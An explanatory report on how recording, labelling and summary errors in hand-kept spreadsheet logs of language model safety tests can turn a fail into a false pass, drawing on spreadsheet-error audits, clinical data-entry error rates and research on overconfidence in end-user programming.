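# Recording errors in informal language model evaluations and their effect on safety conclusions

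## What is an ad hoc evaluation log, and where can it go wrong?

A safety evaluation of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) tests whether the model gives answers that could hurt someone. Some testers use software to send the prompts, store the answers and compute the score, while others do this by hand. An ad hoc evaluation is a test put together for one occasion, without a fixed protocol or a maintained software pipeline. Its log is a spreadsheet, notebook or shared document that records what the tester asked, what the model answered, how someone judged the answer and which settings the model ran under. Testers base their conclusions about the model on this log, so errors in it can make those conclusions wrong even when the test itself was sound.

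A small company might test a chatbot before putting it on its website. An employee writes 200 risky prompts, sends them to the model one at a time, pastes each answer into a spreadsheet and labels it "safe", "harmful" or "unclear". A formula counts the harmful answers and divides by 200. The company decided beforehand that the model would fail if this score reached a threshold of 5 percent. The spreadsheet shows nine harmful answers, or 4.5 percent, so the company launches the chatbot.

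Now suppose the true count was ten. In trial 118, the model gave dangerous advice about combining two medicines, but the log doesn't show it. (A trial is one attempt by one model at one test item, usually one row of the log.) The correct figure is 10 out of 200, which is exactly 5 percent and a fail. The company therefore has a false pass, which is a "pass" that a correct record would have made a "fail". A false fail is the reverse. Both can come from a recording error, which is any difference between what happened in a trial and what is recorded in the log or its summary.

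### Six steps from transcript to verdict

Before the dangerous answer from trial 118 can count towards the verdict, someone has to run the trial, copy the answer, label it, store the row, summarise all the rows and compare the summary with the threshold. The answer can be lost at any of these steps.

A log can go wrong while the test is being run. Suppose a tester picks a new model from a menu, but the page reloads and the menu returns to an older model before the prompt is sent. The older model refuses, and the refusal is recorded under the new model's name, which is still in the sheet's heading. Even careful testers can only record what the interface shows them. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to six public chatbots and recorded the displayed model, the dates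 and the place. For one of the six, the provider did not disclose which exact variant the chosen mode used.

The tester then has to copy the trial's transcript, meaning the full text of the prompt and answer, from the chat window into a spreadsheet cell. The selection may stop too early, so that the sheet holds the model's opening warning but not the instructions below it. Some logs never hold the transcript. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* suggests recording the prompt along with "a description or screenshot of the output", and a description is a paraphrase. Checking the records can't catch errors introduced by later copying. In *Benchmarking large language models for congenital cataract parent counseling*, two researchers compared every answer line by line with the other investigators' collected records and went back to the platform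 where these differed. The study reports that the team entered the answers into Excel after this comparison, so the comparison could not catch errors made during that entry.

The label is the judgment recorded for the trial, and the grader is the person, rule or other model that assigns it. Here the grader recognises that the advice is dangerous but types "safe" out of habit, because the last eleven rows were safe.

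Errors can enter a log while it is stored. A colleague may restore yesterday's version of a shared file, in which row 118 still has a hasty first label of "safe", or a row may be lost during a clean-up. The tester can detect a missing row by comparing the number of rows with a control total, a count known in advance that the log must match (here 200). This check won't detect a changed label. Some storage errors don't affect the verdict. For example, sorting the label column by itself matches labels to the wrong answers but leaves the number of harmful labels unchanged.

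A single extra space may cause an error in the summary. If the grader typed "harmful" with a space after it for trial 118, a formula that counts only cells matching "harmful" exactly will leave that trial out of the total.

The final step, comparing the result with the cut-off, can also go wrong. Suppose the earlier steps were done correctly and the sheet shows ten harmful answers, or 5.0 percent. The rule was to fail the model at "5 percent or more", but the person writing the summary remembers "more than 5 percent" and passes it. The labels themselves can also depend on a cut-off. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, a study of answers about shingles, classed an answer as potentially unsafe when at least three of five raters thought so, which came to 66 of 230 answers. The study also reran its comparison of chatbots with cut-offs of two and four raters.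 Readers can interpret such a count only if the cut-off is recorded next to it.

In the first five versions of the story, the company ends up with the same 4.5 percent, so nobody can tell from that figure where the tenth answer got lost.

### Faults that a perfect record would not cure

If the whole session had been filmed, a recording error is a mistake that someone could find by carefully comparing the film with the log. That comparison would not reveal three other faults.

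One is chance variation. A language model's answers are partly random, so the same prompt may succeed in one attempt and fail in another, as Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* points out. If trial 118 produces dangerous advice on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday, correct logs of the two runs will disagree. Evaluators can deal with this by running each prompt several times. Yu and colleagues ran each prompt once per chatbot and state that they therefore did not assess how much a chatbot's answers vary.

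A test can also measure the wrong thing. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, distinguish the construct (what one wants to know), the measurement (how one observes it) and the criterion (what level is good enough). If the company's 200 prompts are all crude requests that no real customer would type, the log may be flawless and still not measure the chatbot's safety on the website. A milder version of this problem occurs when someone collects striking failures and later turns them into a percentage. Microsoft warns against treating such examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is.

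A grader can also misjudge a response. The cell for trial 118 may contain the full transcript, and the grader may read all of it and still mistakenly believe the combination of medicines is harmless. The entry "safe" then accurately records a mistaken judgment. The remedy is more or better graders, which is why Yu and colleagues used five clinicians and took the majority view on safety.

These problems need different remedies. Running 2,000 prompts instead of 200 reduces the effect of chance but doesn't fix a formula that skips labels with a stray space. Having five clinicians label the responses doesn't help if their labels are entered one row too low. Rerunning a trial is also a poor way to look for recording errors. If the model refuses on the second attempt at trial 118, the tester can't tell whether the log was wrong or the model simply answered differently this time. To check the original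 entry, the tester needs the transcript, which may not have been kept.

Published studies have often not given readers that chance. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 studies found in a search up to October 2023. Of these, 65 included the chatbots' full responses, 54 gave the date of the queries, and one fully described the model version. The research teams behind those studies may well have recorded more than they published, and practice may have improved since.

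The line between recording and judging blurs when the meaning of a label changes during the work. For example, a grader might label risky answers with a clear warning "harmful" until around trial 60, then decide that they are "safe". Each label accurately records the grader's judgment at the time, so no individual row contains a recording error. But the summary falsely presents all 200 labels as if they followed one standard. A reasonable test is whether the grader wrote the change down. If there is a note at row 60, the change is a grading decision that others can dispute or reverse, but without a note, the log is an inaccurate record of what the grader did.

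Informal testing is prone to this kind of drift because people often find out what they care about by reading answers. One developer told van der Maden and colleagues about a "big list of quality markers that I've noticed over time". Yu and colleagues' raters instead practised on 30 answers from outside the test set and worked out their disagreements before scoring the test answers.

### The Panko and Halverson classification

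The six steps show where an error occurs. Spreadsheet researchers have mostly sorted errors by kind, and many later schemes build on the one Raymond Panko and Richard Halverson published in 1996. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) explains that the scheme first separates quantitative errors, which make a final value wrong, from qualitative errors, which don't do so yet. Typing 200 into the company's formula is a qualitative error because the result stays correct until someone adds 40 prompts and the formula still divides by 200.

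Quantitative errors come in three types:

- Mechanical errors are slips in typing or pointing. The grader means "harmful" and picks "safe" from the drop-down list.
- Logic errors are wrong formulas, because the author chose the wrong method or expressed the right one badly. Suppose 150 of the prompts concern medicine and 50 concern privacy, and all ten harmful answers are medical. The failure rates are 6.7 percent and 0 percent. Someone averages the two, gets 3.3 percent, and passes a model whose true rate is 5 percent.
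- Omissions are things left out that should be there. The model refuses at first, the tester types "go on", and the model complies. The sheet has one column for one answer, so the refusal goes in and the rest doesn't.

Panko and Halverson also proposed ways of counting, among them the cell error rate, the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error.

By 2008 Panko found the category of mechanical errors too broad. Following the psychologists James Reason and Donald Norman, Panko divided errors into mistakes (the plan was wrong), slips (the plan was right but the action was wrong) and lapses (the plan was right but memory failed). In spreadsheets from 82 people who had each built an income forecast, mechanical errors had made up 41 percent of all errors. Under the new categories, 19 percent were slips and 22 percent were lapses. Many of the lapses happened as people read a series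 of unit costs from the instructions. A tester who reads ten answers in a row and then types ten labels from memory risks the same kind of error.

In 2010, Panko and Salvatore Aurigemma revised the scheme again, keeping the split between qualitative and quantitative errors. They divided quantitative errors into planning errors, which come before the user starts typing a formula or selecting a tool, and execution errors, which come after and include slips and lapses. Chan, Caputi and colleagues (2010), in *Applying an Error Taxonomy to Examine Inexperienced Spreadsheet Users' Planning and Execution*, report that 82 percent of the errors in 39 student spreadsheets were planning errors. They compare this with a study of spreadsheets in working use, where only 32 percent were errors of logic in formulas. Because the mix of errors differed so much between two sets of ordinary spreadsheets, neither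 is a safe guide to the mix in evaluation logs. Panko also concedes that the 1996 scheme neglected data entry, and the company's log consists of 200 typed labels and one formula. Slips and lapses would probably make up a larger share of the errors there, but that is an inference.

Researchers don't always agree on how to apply these classes to a finished sheet. In Panko and Halverson's experiment, the two researchers agreed on nearly all of 209 errors. They disagreed about three people who had added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them, which one researcher called bad logic and the other a slip. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) found no generally accepted classification, and they argue that an auditor who sees only the finished formula often can't tell a misunderstanding from a typing accident. Two judges in the study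 by Chan and colleagues had screen recordings of every click, but they agreed less than 70 percent of the time at first and reached 97 percent only after several rounds of discussion.

A wrong "safe" in row 118 is also ambiguous, because a slip, a lapse and an honest misjudgment all produce the same label. A short note can distinguish them. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company commonly asks outside experts who test its models for harmful behaviour to record the prompt and answer, the category of the finding, a risk level, and how they arrived at that level. If the note for trial 118 reads "dangerous drug combination" and the label reads "safe", the grader evidently recognised the danger but entered the wrong label.

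### How common are hand-kept logs?

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report what share of model evaluations people record in spreadsheets or by hand. The available evidence shows only that people still do this.

Van der Maden and colleagues took the closest look at informal evaluation, interviewing 19 people building products on language models between February and May 2025. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks". The designer of a writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters and scored the results out of ten in "a gigantic spreadsheet". A data scientist generated answers under various settings and put them in an Excel sheet for users to rate. Only six of the 19 described documenting and sharing their evaluation practices. The interviewees mostly judged quality rather than safety, and 19 volunteers are too few to estimate a percentage for the field. Van der Maden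 and colleagues also cite an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, with 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6 percent of the effort, though people can test by hand and still have software record the results.

Microsoft's official guide also describes a shared Excel spreadsheet as often the simplest way to collect the results of red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for harmful output. Medical researchers use Excel too. Yu and colleagues moved 252 chatbot answers into it in 2026, and *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, which had physicians assess models' answers to difficult cases, collected all its data there. Both studies followed a written procedure, which the company's employee did not have.

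Researchers call that employee an end-user programmer, someone who writes formulas or scripts to get their own work done but is not a professional software developer. The figures on end-user programmers in general are firmer, though old. The Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project's *Results of On-line Survey of Spreadsheet Usage*, based on 1,597 responses from 2005 and 2006, reports that 81 percent of respondents usually worked on spreadsheets alone, and that 91 percent of those who built spreadsheets never used a formal development method. If people who test language models in spreadsheets work in similar ways, most ad hoc logs have one author and no second reader.

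## How often do people make mistakes in spreadsheets and hand-kept records?

No one appears to have counted the mistakes in a sample of ad hoc evaluation logs, but researchers have studied errors in two related kinds of record. They have checked spreadsheets, mostly in business, since the 1980s, and medical researchers have measured how accurately staff copy patient data into databases. The average rates range from about one error in 700 entries to about one in 15, partly because some tasks were harder than others and partly because the teams defined errors differently.

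### Panko's collection of audits and experiments

Raymond Panko, who helped devise the classification of errors described earlier, lists seven audits of 367 spreadsheets in use at organisations in *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000). The auditors reported errors in 24 percent of the spreadsheets overall, but 273 came from a single British tax audit that counted only errors large enough to require an additional tax payment. In the audits from 1997 onwards, which generally used better methods, 49 of 54 spreadsheets (91 percent) had errors.

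Two accounting firms supplied 45 of those 54 spreadsheets. Coopers & Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if it was off by at least 5 percent, and KPMG counted only "major errors", so the share with any error at all may have been even higher. But these weren't random samples. A company might pay for an audit because a spreadsheet is important, in which case its builders were probably careful, or because someone already suspects it is wrong.

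Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports a larger total of 85 spreadsheets, 94 percent of which had errors. Most of the added spreadsheets are 30 financial models, all of which had errors.

Field auditors never know how many errors they have missed. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving people a written task with a known answer, such as preparing a bid to build a wall or a two-year income forecast for a maker of slow cookers, and comparing each finished spreadsheet with the correct solution. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) explain in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that researchers usually count an error only in the cell where it starts. If someone types a wrong price and twelve later cells use it, that counts as one error.

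Across 14 such experiments, in which 967 people worked alone, Panko reports an average cell error rate of 3.9 percent. In the list from 2000, MBA students with considerable spreadsheet experience got 1.1 percent of cells wrong in the wall task, while another experiment found a rate of 21 percent. That second experiment looked only at formula cells and counted errors before people could correct them, so its rate includes mistakes that people might have fixed before finishing. When Panko and a colleague compared undergraduates, inexperienced MBA students and MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development, they found no significant difference in error rates.

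Panko considers 3.9 percent unsurprising, because people get about 1 to 5 percent of actions wrong in many tasks of similar difficulty. For example, Panko reports errors in 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines in four large collections of industry code inspections. For simpler actions, such as flipping a switch, the rate is about one in 200. If Panko is right that the difficulty of a task largely determines its error rate, figures from one field can serve as a rough guide to another.

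### The Dartmouth audits

Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson of Dartmouth College doubted that averages of this kind were reliable. In their review of the literature, they examined Panko's figure of 5.2 percent of cells with errors, a weighted average from 43 audited spreadsheets. They point out that 30 of the 43 were the financial models mentioned above, and that the 6.9 percent rate for those models was the share of distinct formulas about which auditors had raised an "issue" with the developer on first seeing the model, rather than an error rate. The developers then revised each model six times on average before finishing it. Without those 30 models, the weighted average drops from 5.2 percent to about 1.3 percent.

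The review also notes that in 2003, experienced consultants who audited spreadsheets told Panko that about 5 percent of spreadsheets had serious errors. KPMG had reported major errors in 91 percent. Without shared definitions of "serious" and "major", it is unclear how much these figures conflict.

The Dartmouth group then ran its own audits and published the procedure in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008). It trained students and recent graduates for about ten hours each to act as auditors. They ran two programs that flag suspicious cells, studied maps showing where a formula did not match the pattern of neighbouring cells, and read every formula they had not yet checked. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and could not question the people who built it.

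The auditors found errors in 47 of 50 spreadsheets. Of the 270,722 formula cells, 4,855 (1.79 percent) were wrong. These came from 483 separate mistakes, which affected about ten cells each on average. One spreadsheet contained more than a third of all the wrong cells.

A large part of the total depends on whether "hard-coding", typing a number directly into a formula, counts as an error. The auditors counted it even when the result was correct, as with the 200 in the company's formula. Hard-coding accounted for 2,111 of the 4,855 cells, and leaving it out lowers the rate to 1.0 percent. The Dartmouth group's own estimates for this sample range from a little under 1 percent to 1.8 percent, depending on the definition of an error.

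For another set of 25 spreadsheets, the group did ask the builders about suspected errors. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) reproduces the results. Five organisations each volunteered five spreadsheets, and two researchers examined each one independently. They then asked the developer which suspected errors were real, which were merely poor practice and which weren't problems at all. Of 381 suspected errors, 117 were real. The researchers corrected each of these and recorded how much the result changed. In 47 cases the result stayed the same, while the largest error shifted a result by 110 million dollars.

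The share of bad spreadsheets therefore depends heavily on what counts as bad. Sixteen of the 25 contained a confirmed error, but only 11 contained one that changed a result. The number of errors in a spreadsheet was also a poor guide to how much they changed its results. One spreadsheet had 44 confirmed errors, the largest of which changed a result by $0.22 million, while the spreadsheet with the $110 million error had seven. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) concludes that counting wrong cells is not enough to understand the problem.

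All five spreadsheets from one small consulting company were free of errors. Croll calculates that if a quarter of corporate spreadsheets are error-free, five clean ones would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The calculation assumes the five are independent, although they came from the same company. Their shared origin does support Croll's broader point that the company probably had an unusually good way of working. An average error rate can hide large differences between organisations, and presumably between individual testers too.

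Croll's paper itself contains a copying error. The text gives 177 confirmed errors, 79 of which changed a result, but the table gives 117 and 70, and its rows add up to those totals. The text therefore overstates the number of errors by about half.

### Why the two groups' rates differ

Panko's experiments give an average of 3.9 percent, about twice the highest Dartmouth figure. The two figures measure different things because Panko's experimenters knew the correct solution and could see when someone had left something out, while the Dartmouth auditors had only the finished spreadsheet. If a budget omits the cost of insurance, an outsider reading its formulas may see nothing wrong. Omissions made up 31 percent of the errors in one of the experiments that Panko describes, but only 13 of the 483 mistakes that the Dartmouth auditors found, so the auditors probably missed many.

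The groups also counted differently. In experiments, researchers usually count a mistake once, where it starts. The Dartmouth group counted every formula cell that repeated a mistake and divided by the total number of formula cells, most of which were copies. Counting only distinct formulas would not solve this problem, because software packages identify copies differently. For the same 50 spreadsheets, one of the Dartmouth group's programs gave a median of 105 distinct formulas and the other gave 193.

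The studies also checked spreadsheets at different stages. Experimenters check a spreadsheet as soon as its builder finishes, whereas the Dartmouth spreadsheets had been in use for some time. Powell and colleagues suggest that spreadsheets may improve over time as their users find errors. But Aurigemma and Panko argue that inspectors find almost as many errors in working spreadsheets as experimenters find in new ones, which suggests that users correct few errors. The evidence for this is limited because few field audits reported an error rate per cell.

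The length of the search also matters. Aurigemma and Panko put a commercial inspection at about 50 hours for each of three to five people, while the Dartmouth audits averaged 3.25 hours. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko complains more generally that inspections of working spreadsheets often use a single inspector who hasn't had the spreadsheet properly explained beforehand. In experiments, people searching a spreadsheet found about 60 percent of its errors on average. If the Dartmouth auditors did equally well, the 1.8 percent error rate they found would imply a true rate of about 3 percent. That is a guess, but a short search could explain much of the gap.

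The builders' answers suggest that the error counts may be too high. Builders confirmed fewer than a third of the suspected errors in the set of 25 spreadsheets. Nobody asked the builders of the set of 50 about the errors found there, so some of the 4,855 cells may have been deliberate choices that looked odd to an outsider. But builders are biased too, because confirming an error means admitting to it.

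An error rate of 1 to 5 percent is about as precise an estimate as the evidence allows. The Dartmouth group gave the same range when it summarised the literature in 2009.

### From one cell to a whole result

An error rate of 1 or 2 percent may sound harmless, but a result usually depends on many cells. Suppose each cell has a probability *e* of being wrong. It then has a probability of 1 − *e* of being right. If errors occur independently, the probability that all *N* cells are right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability of at least one error is whatever remains:

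P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

For a result that depends on 50 cells, the probability of at least one error is about 39 percent when *e* is 1 percent and about 86 percent when *e* is 3.9 percent. With 100 cells and a rate of 1 percent, it is 63 percent. This is why the same research can find that people get nearly every cell right and that most large spreadsheets contain an error.

The formula works fairly well for small tasks. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko had 72 students build the spreadsheet for the wall problem. They got 1.7 percent of cells wrong and made an average of 0.4 errors per spreadsheet, which implies about 24 cells each. For 24 cells, the formula predicts errors in about a third of the spreadsheets, and the actual share was 38 percent.

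Errors often come in groups, so estimating how many records contain an error from the error rate per entry can fail badly. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a medical study in which staff at four sites entered data twice and a supervisor corrected the differences. At the site in Dioro, 2.12 percent of entries were wrong at first. The errors were confined to 44 percent of participants, who had about 33 each. Each participant had about 690 entries, so if errors had been independent, practically every participant would have had at least one. At Gambissara, only 0.015 percent of entries were wrong, but this was still enough to affect nearly 8 percent of participants.

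A tester who pastes a column of labels one row too low may put dozens of labels next to the wrong answers at once. Grouped errors like these leave more logs untouched than the same number of scattered errors would, but they damage the affected logs more. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how quickly small risks add up, and it often overstates the chance that a particular record contains an error.

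An error rate also doesn't measure the size of each error. One wrong cell in a chain of calculations can make every result that depends on it wrong, whereas one wrong label in a count of harmful answers changes the total by one, and two opposite mistakes cancel out.

### Copying and typing in clinical research

Most cells in a hand-kept log contain typed or pasted values, not formulas. Clinical researchers have studied this kind of work in more detail than spreadsheet researchers have. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 93 papers from 1978 to 2008 and pooled their error rates. It defined the error rate as errors divided by values inspected, and distinguished several ways of getting data into a database.

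In abstraction, a person reads through a patient's medical record, finds the relevant fact and writes it down. The pooled error rate for this method was 6.57 percent. In single data entry, one person types values from the labelled boxes of a structured form, and the rate was 0.29 percent. In double data entry, two people type the same form independently and a third resolves any differences, and the rate was 0.14 percent. The error rate for abstraction was therefore more than twenty times the rate for single data entry.

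The rates behind these averages varied widely, from 0.7 to almost 28 percent for abstraction and from 0.04 to 6.5 percent for single entry. Some of this variation comes from differences in how teams count errors. One team may count a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while another allows a window of several days. Garza and colleagues note that such choices alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Very few of the papers reported controlled studies, so the teams that chose double entry may just have been more careful. Garza and colleagues also think the published rates are probably too low, because teams with embarrassing error rates have less reason to publish them.

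Extracting error rates from the papers was itself a form of abstraction. One team member did this, then repeated it for a tenth of the papers at least a year later. The two readings were 97 percent consistent on the number of values inspected but only 85 percent consistent on the number of errors.

A stricter definition of an error can give a much higher rate. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate of about 30 percent for one person taking data from research articles, where "any small discrepancy from the reference standard" counted as an error. Many such discrepancies would not change a conclusion, just as 47 of the 117 confirmed spreadsheet errors did not change a result.

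### How far do these rates carry over to evaluation logs?

In one respect, the experiments resemble ad hoc evaluation logs more than the field audits do. Powell and colleagues warn against applying error rates from experiments to business spreadsheets, because the spreadsheets in experiments are typically small, built quickly by one person and rarely used again. Ad hoc evaluation logs often share these traits. But the people in the experiments mostly had to work out formulas, while the company's employee mostly typed labels.

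The field audits are weak evidence about typed entries, because an auditor who has only the spreadsheet can't tell that a 45 should have been a 54. The Dartmouth auditors classed only 6 of the 483 mistakes they found as wrong input data, although half of the spreadsheets had more than 560 typed numbers. Powell and colleagues report in their review that when other researchers interviewed 45 managers who relied on spreadsheets, the managers mentioned inaccurate data more often than any other problem. But mistyped numbers were "quite rare", according to Panko, in experiments where the correct number was known. This agrees with the low error rate for single data entry in clinical research.

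Labelling an answer can resemble data entry or abstraction, depending on how the grader works. Typing marks from a printed sheet into a spreadsheet is close to single data entry. Reading a 600-word answer on the screen, deciding whether any of it is dangerous and typing one word is closer to abstraction. Even then, 6.57 percent is probably too high for recording errors alone. The clinical figure can include cases in which someone misunderstood the medical record, but a grader's honest misjudgment is not a recording error. Abstracting a medical record may also require finding dozens of facts, while a grader usually answers one question per transcript.

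The table below applies each rate to the company's 200 labels. The rates come from other kinds of work, so the results are inferred rather than measured from evaluation logs. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

| Rate borrowed from | Source | Error rate | Wrong labels expected in 200 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double data entry | Garza and colleagues | 0.14% | 0.3 | 24% |
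| Single data entry | Garza and colleagues | 0.29% | 0.6 | 44% |
| Formula cells in working spreadsheets | Powell and colleagues | 1.79% | 3.6 | 97% |
| Cells in spreadsheet experiments | Panko | 3.9% | 7.8 | over 99% |
| Abstraction from medical records | Garza and colleagues | 6.57% | 13.1 | over 99% |

The row for single data entry seems the most reasonable starting point for a tester who copies finished labels. For a tester who reads and labels in one go, the true error rate is probably between that row and the last one. At the single-entry rate, the log should have no wrong labels or perhaps one, while at the rate in the last row it would have more wrong labels than the nine harmful answers the company reports.

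Some differences between the two settings suggest that testers make more mistakes than clinical staff. Clinical researchers often use fixed forms, and some of their software rejects impossible values. An ad hoc tester may invent the columns while working, and a spreadsheet with no checks will accept a misspelled label such as "harmfull". Other differences favour the tester, who chooses among three labels rather than hundreds of possible blood pressures and can paste a transcript instead of retyping it. The evidence is also old, which makes the comparison harder. Garza and colleagues stopped at 2008 because clinical researchers were then moving to web-based data entry, and later papers rarely described their methods well enough to use.

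Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences. The borrowed error rates also don't show the direction of the mistakes. If graders type "safe" for harmful answers more often than they type "harmful" for safe ones, even a low error rate could make models look safer than they are.

Measuring how often evaluation logs contain errors would not be technically difficult. A second person could compare every row in a collection of old logs with the saved transcript and ask the original grader about each difference, much as the Dartmouth group did with its 25 spreadsheets. A fair sample would be harder to find, because the check requires saved transcripts, and testers who keep them are probably more careful than those who don't.

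## Why do careful people miss their own errors?

Testers who save their transcripts could check every label against them, but they have little reason to if the log looks right. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in people who write their own spreadsheets and scripts. These people are often confident in work that contains errors, and their software gives them few reasons to doubt it.

### Programming as a means to an end

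*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) surveys more than a decade of research on end-user programming, which it defines as programming done to get a result needed for some other task. This includes a teacher building a spreadsheet of grades, but also an experienced engineer writing twenty lines of code to score one batch of chatbot answers. The engineer will probably make fewer mistakes than the teacher, but is unlikely to take as much care as they would when writing software for customers.

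Professional developers usually write down what a program should do before they build it, but end-user programmers rarely do, because they are their own customers and often discover what they want as they build. Suppose the company's chatbot crashes in three of the 200 trials, and the employee has never decided whether such trials count. The formula divides by 200 rather than 197, and without a written rule nobody can say whether that is a mistake.

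End-user programmers also reuse old work by copying it. In field studies of CoScripter, a tool for automating tasks and sharing the scripts, users regularly copied other people's scripts as starting points, even when the people who wrote them had never intended this. Later improvements to an original did not reach the copies. Similarly, if a colleague copies the company's log to test another chatbot and the employee then fixes a formula in the original, the copy will still contain the fault.

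People spend little time on testing because it doesn't seem to bring them closer to their real goal. Ko and colleagues cite a study of scientists who wrote their own software and thought testing was unimportant compared with the other risks in their research. When something visibly breaks, end-user programmers often change the program until it appears to work, which can introduce new errors. A tester who keeps changing a formula until the error message disappears may end up with one that runs but counts the wrong thing.

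### How sure people are of their spreadsheets

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) describes a 1987 experiment in which nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers each built three spreadsheets. All nine made at least one error, and 63 percent of the 27 spreadsheets were wrong. On average, the developers had rated themselves "quite confident", which was four on a five-point scale. It is hard to know what chance of error someone has in mind when choosing a four, so Panko ran two experiments that asked people for a percentage.

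In the first experiment, 80 business students built a spreadsheet to forecast income for a maker of slow cookers, using salaries, rent, taxes, unit costs and expected sales. Thirty-five worked alone and 45 worked in groups of three. Afterwards they estimated the probability that their spreadsheet contained an error.

The students who worked alone gave an average estimate of 18 percent, but 86 percent of their spreadsheets were wrong. None of the 35 gave an estimate that high. The students who worked in groups gave an average estimate of 13 percent, and only 27 percent of their spreadsheets were wrong. Working in a group made the students far more accurate but only slightly more confident, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Panko showed one class the results and asked the students who had worked alone whether they thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet,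 and well over half raised their hands.

In the second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets: a harder version of the income forecast and the bid to build a wall. Panko had made the wall task simple and free of specialist knowledge because critics could object that earlier tasks were too difficult. Before starting, 28 students read a warning that 80 percent of earlier participants had made errors in the forecast and 40 percent in the wall task. The table compares the average estimates that students in both experiments made after finishing with the actual results.

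| Task | Who built it | Estimated chance of an error | Spreadsheets with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income forecast | 35 students working alone | 18% | 86% |
| Income forecast | 15 groups of three | 13% | 27% |
| Harder forecast | 27 students without a warning | 30% | 85% |
| Harder forecast | 28 students with a warning | 52% | 68% |
| Wall bid | 27 students without a warning | 31% | 52% |
| Wall bid | 28 students with a warning | 34% | 46% |

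Two of the 27 students who got no warning (7 percent) got both spreadsheets right, compared with seven of the 28 who were warned (25 percent). Panko describes this as more than a tripling, but the numbers are small, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which does not check whether a warning makes people do worse.

The warning's effect on confidence also faded. Before building the wall spreadsheet, the warned students put their chance of an error at 53 percent. By the end they put it at 34 percent, almost the same as the students who had read no warning. Panko thinks this happens because people find and fix some mistakes as they work, and each one they catch makes them feel better at catching mistakes, even though they don't learn how many are left. He compares this with a simulation study in which ships' officers repeatedly steered too close to other vessels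 and grew more confident in their skills when they avoided a collision.

People also seem to underestimate how quickly small chances of error add up. Panko asked the students in the second experiment how likely they were to make an error in a single cell, and their average answer was 12.5 percent. The correct forecast had 42 cells and the correct wall spreadsheet had 25. If errors are independent, a rate of 12.5 percent per cell makes at least one error 99.6 percent likely in the forecast and 96.5 percent likely in the wall spreadsheet, but the students gave much lower estimates for each spreadsheet as a whole. Their estimate for single cells was too high, since the average error rate in such experiments is about 4 percent, yet they were still too optimistic about the results that depended on those cells. A tester may likewise admit to occasionally mistyping a label without concluding that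 a log of 200 labels could easily contain a wrong one.

Experience doesn't cure overconfidence unless people find out how often they were wrong. Panko cites research on expert bridge players, who analyse each hand afterwards and judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers see just as many cards but don't need to analyse the outcome, and they judge their chances no better than lay people. Programmers are overconfident too, but Ko and colleagues report that this subsides with experience, perhaps because they regularly test their code and see their mistakes.

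People who never test their spreadsheets don't get this feedback. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, describe a vicious cycle in which organisations that don't test never learn how common errors are, and so see no need to test. They may not learn from the consequences either. If a company buys another firm based on a faulty spreadsheet and the purchase goes badly, its managers can easily blame unforeseen circumstances. Similarly, a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice after launch could blame an unusual question from a customer and never check row 118.

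The students worked for extra course credit, so they had less at stake than someone testing a medical chatbot. Their tasks were also harder than typing labels. In research on overconfidence generally, people's accuracy falls a lot as tasks get harder, but their confidence falls only slightly. Testers are therefore probably less overconfident about individual labels than these students were about their forecasts. The formulas that summarise the labels are more like what the students built.

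### Wrong numbers that look right

Overconfidence does more damage when spreadsheet errors are hard to see. A formula that divides by an empty cell produces an error message, but a formula that counts the wrong rows still returns an ordinary number. A wrong result with no sign of an error is called a silent failure.

For instance, the company's employee might write the counting formula when the log has 180 rows and later add 20 more, one of which contains a harmful answer. The formula still covers only the first 180 rows, so it counts nine harmful answers instead of ten. Dividing by 200 gives 4.5 percent instead of 5 percent. The employee would have checked the formula if the result had been 450 percent, but 4.5 percent looks plausible.

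Wrong answers in the wall task can be believable. The instructions specified a crew of two, working three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each. According to Panko, more than half of the errors in this task were omissions, and in nearly all of these the participant left out the number of workers, days or hours. The correct bid for a brick wall is $1,372.80. A participant who forgets the second worker bids $998.40, which is 27 percent too low but still a reasonable price for a wall.

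Such mistakes are hard to notice in a spreadsheet because a cell normally displays its result and shows the formula only when someone selects it. The employee can read the whole log and see only labels and a percentage. Ko and colleagues point out that Excel tends to produce output even when there are errors, and they suggest that this leads to overconfidence. They also cite experiments in which people became more overconfident when a program showed them its results immediately without indicating whether these were correct.

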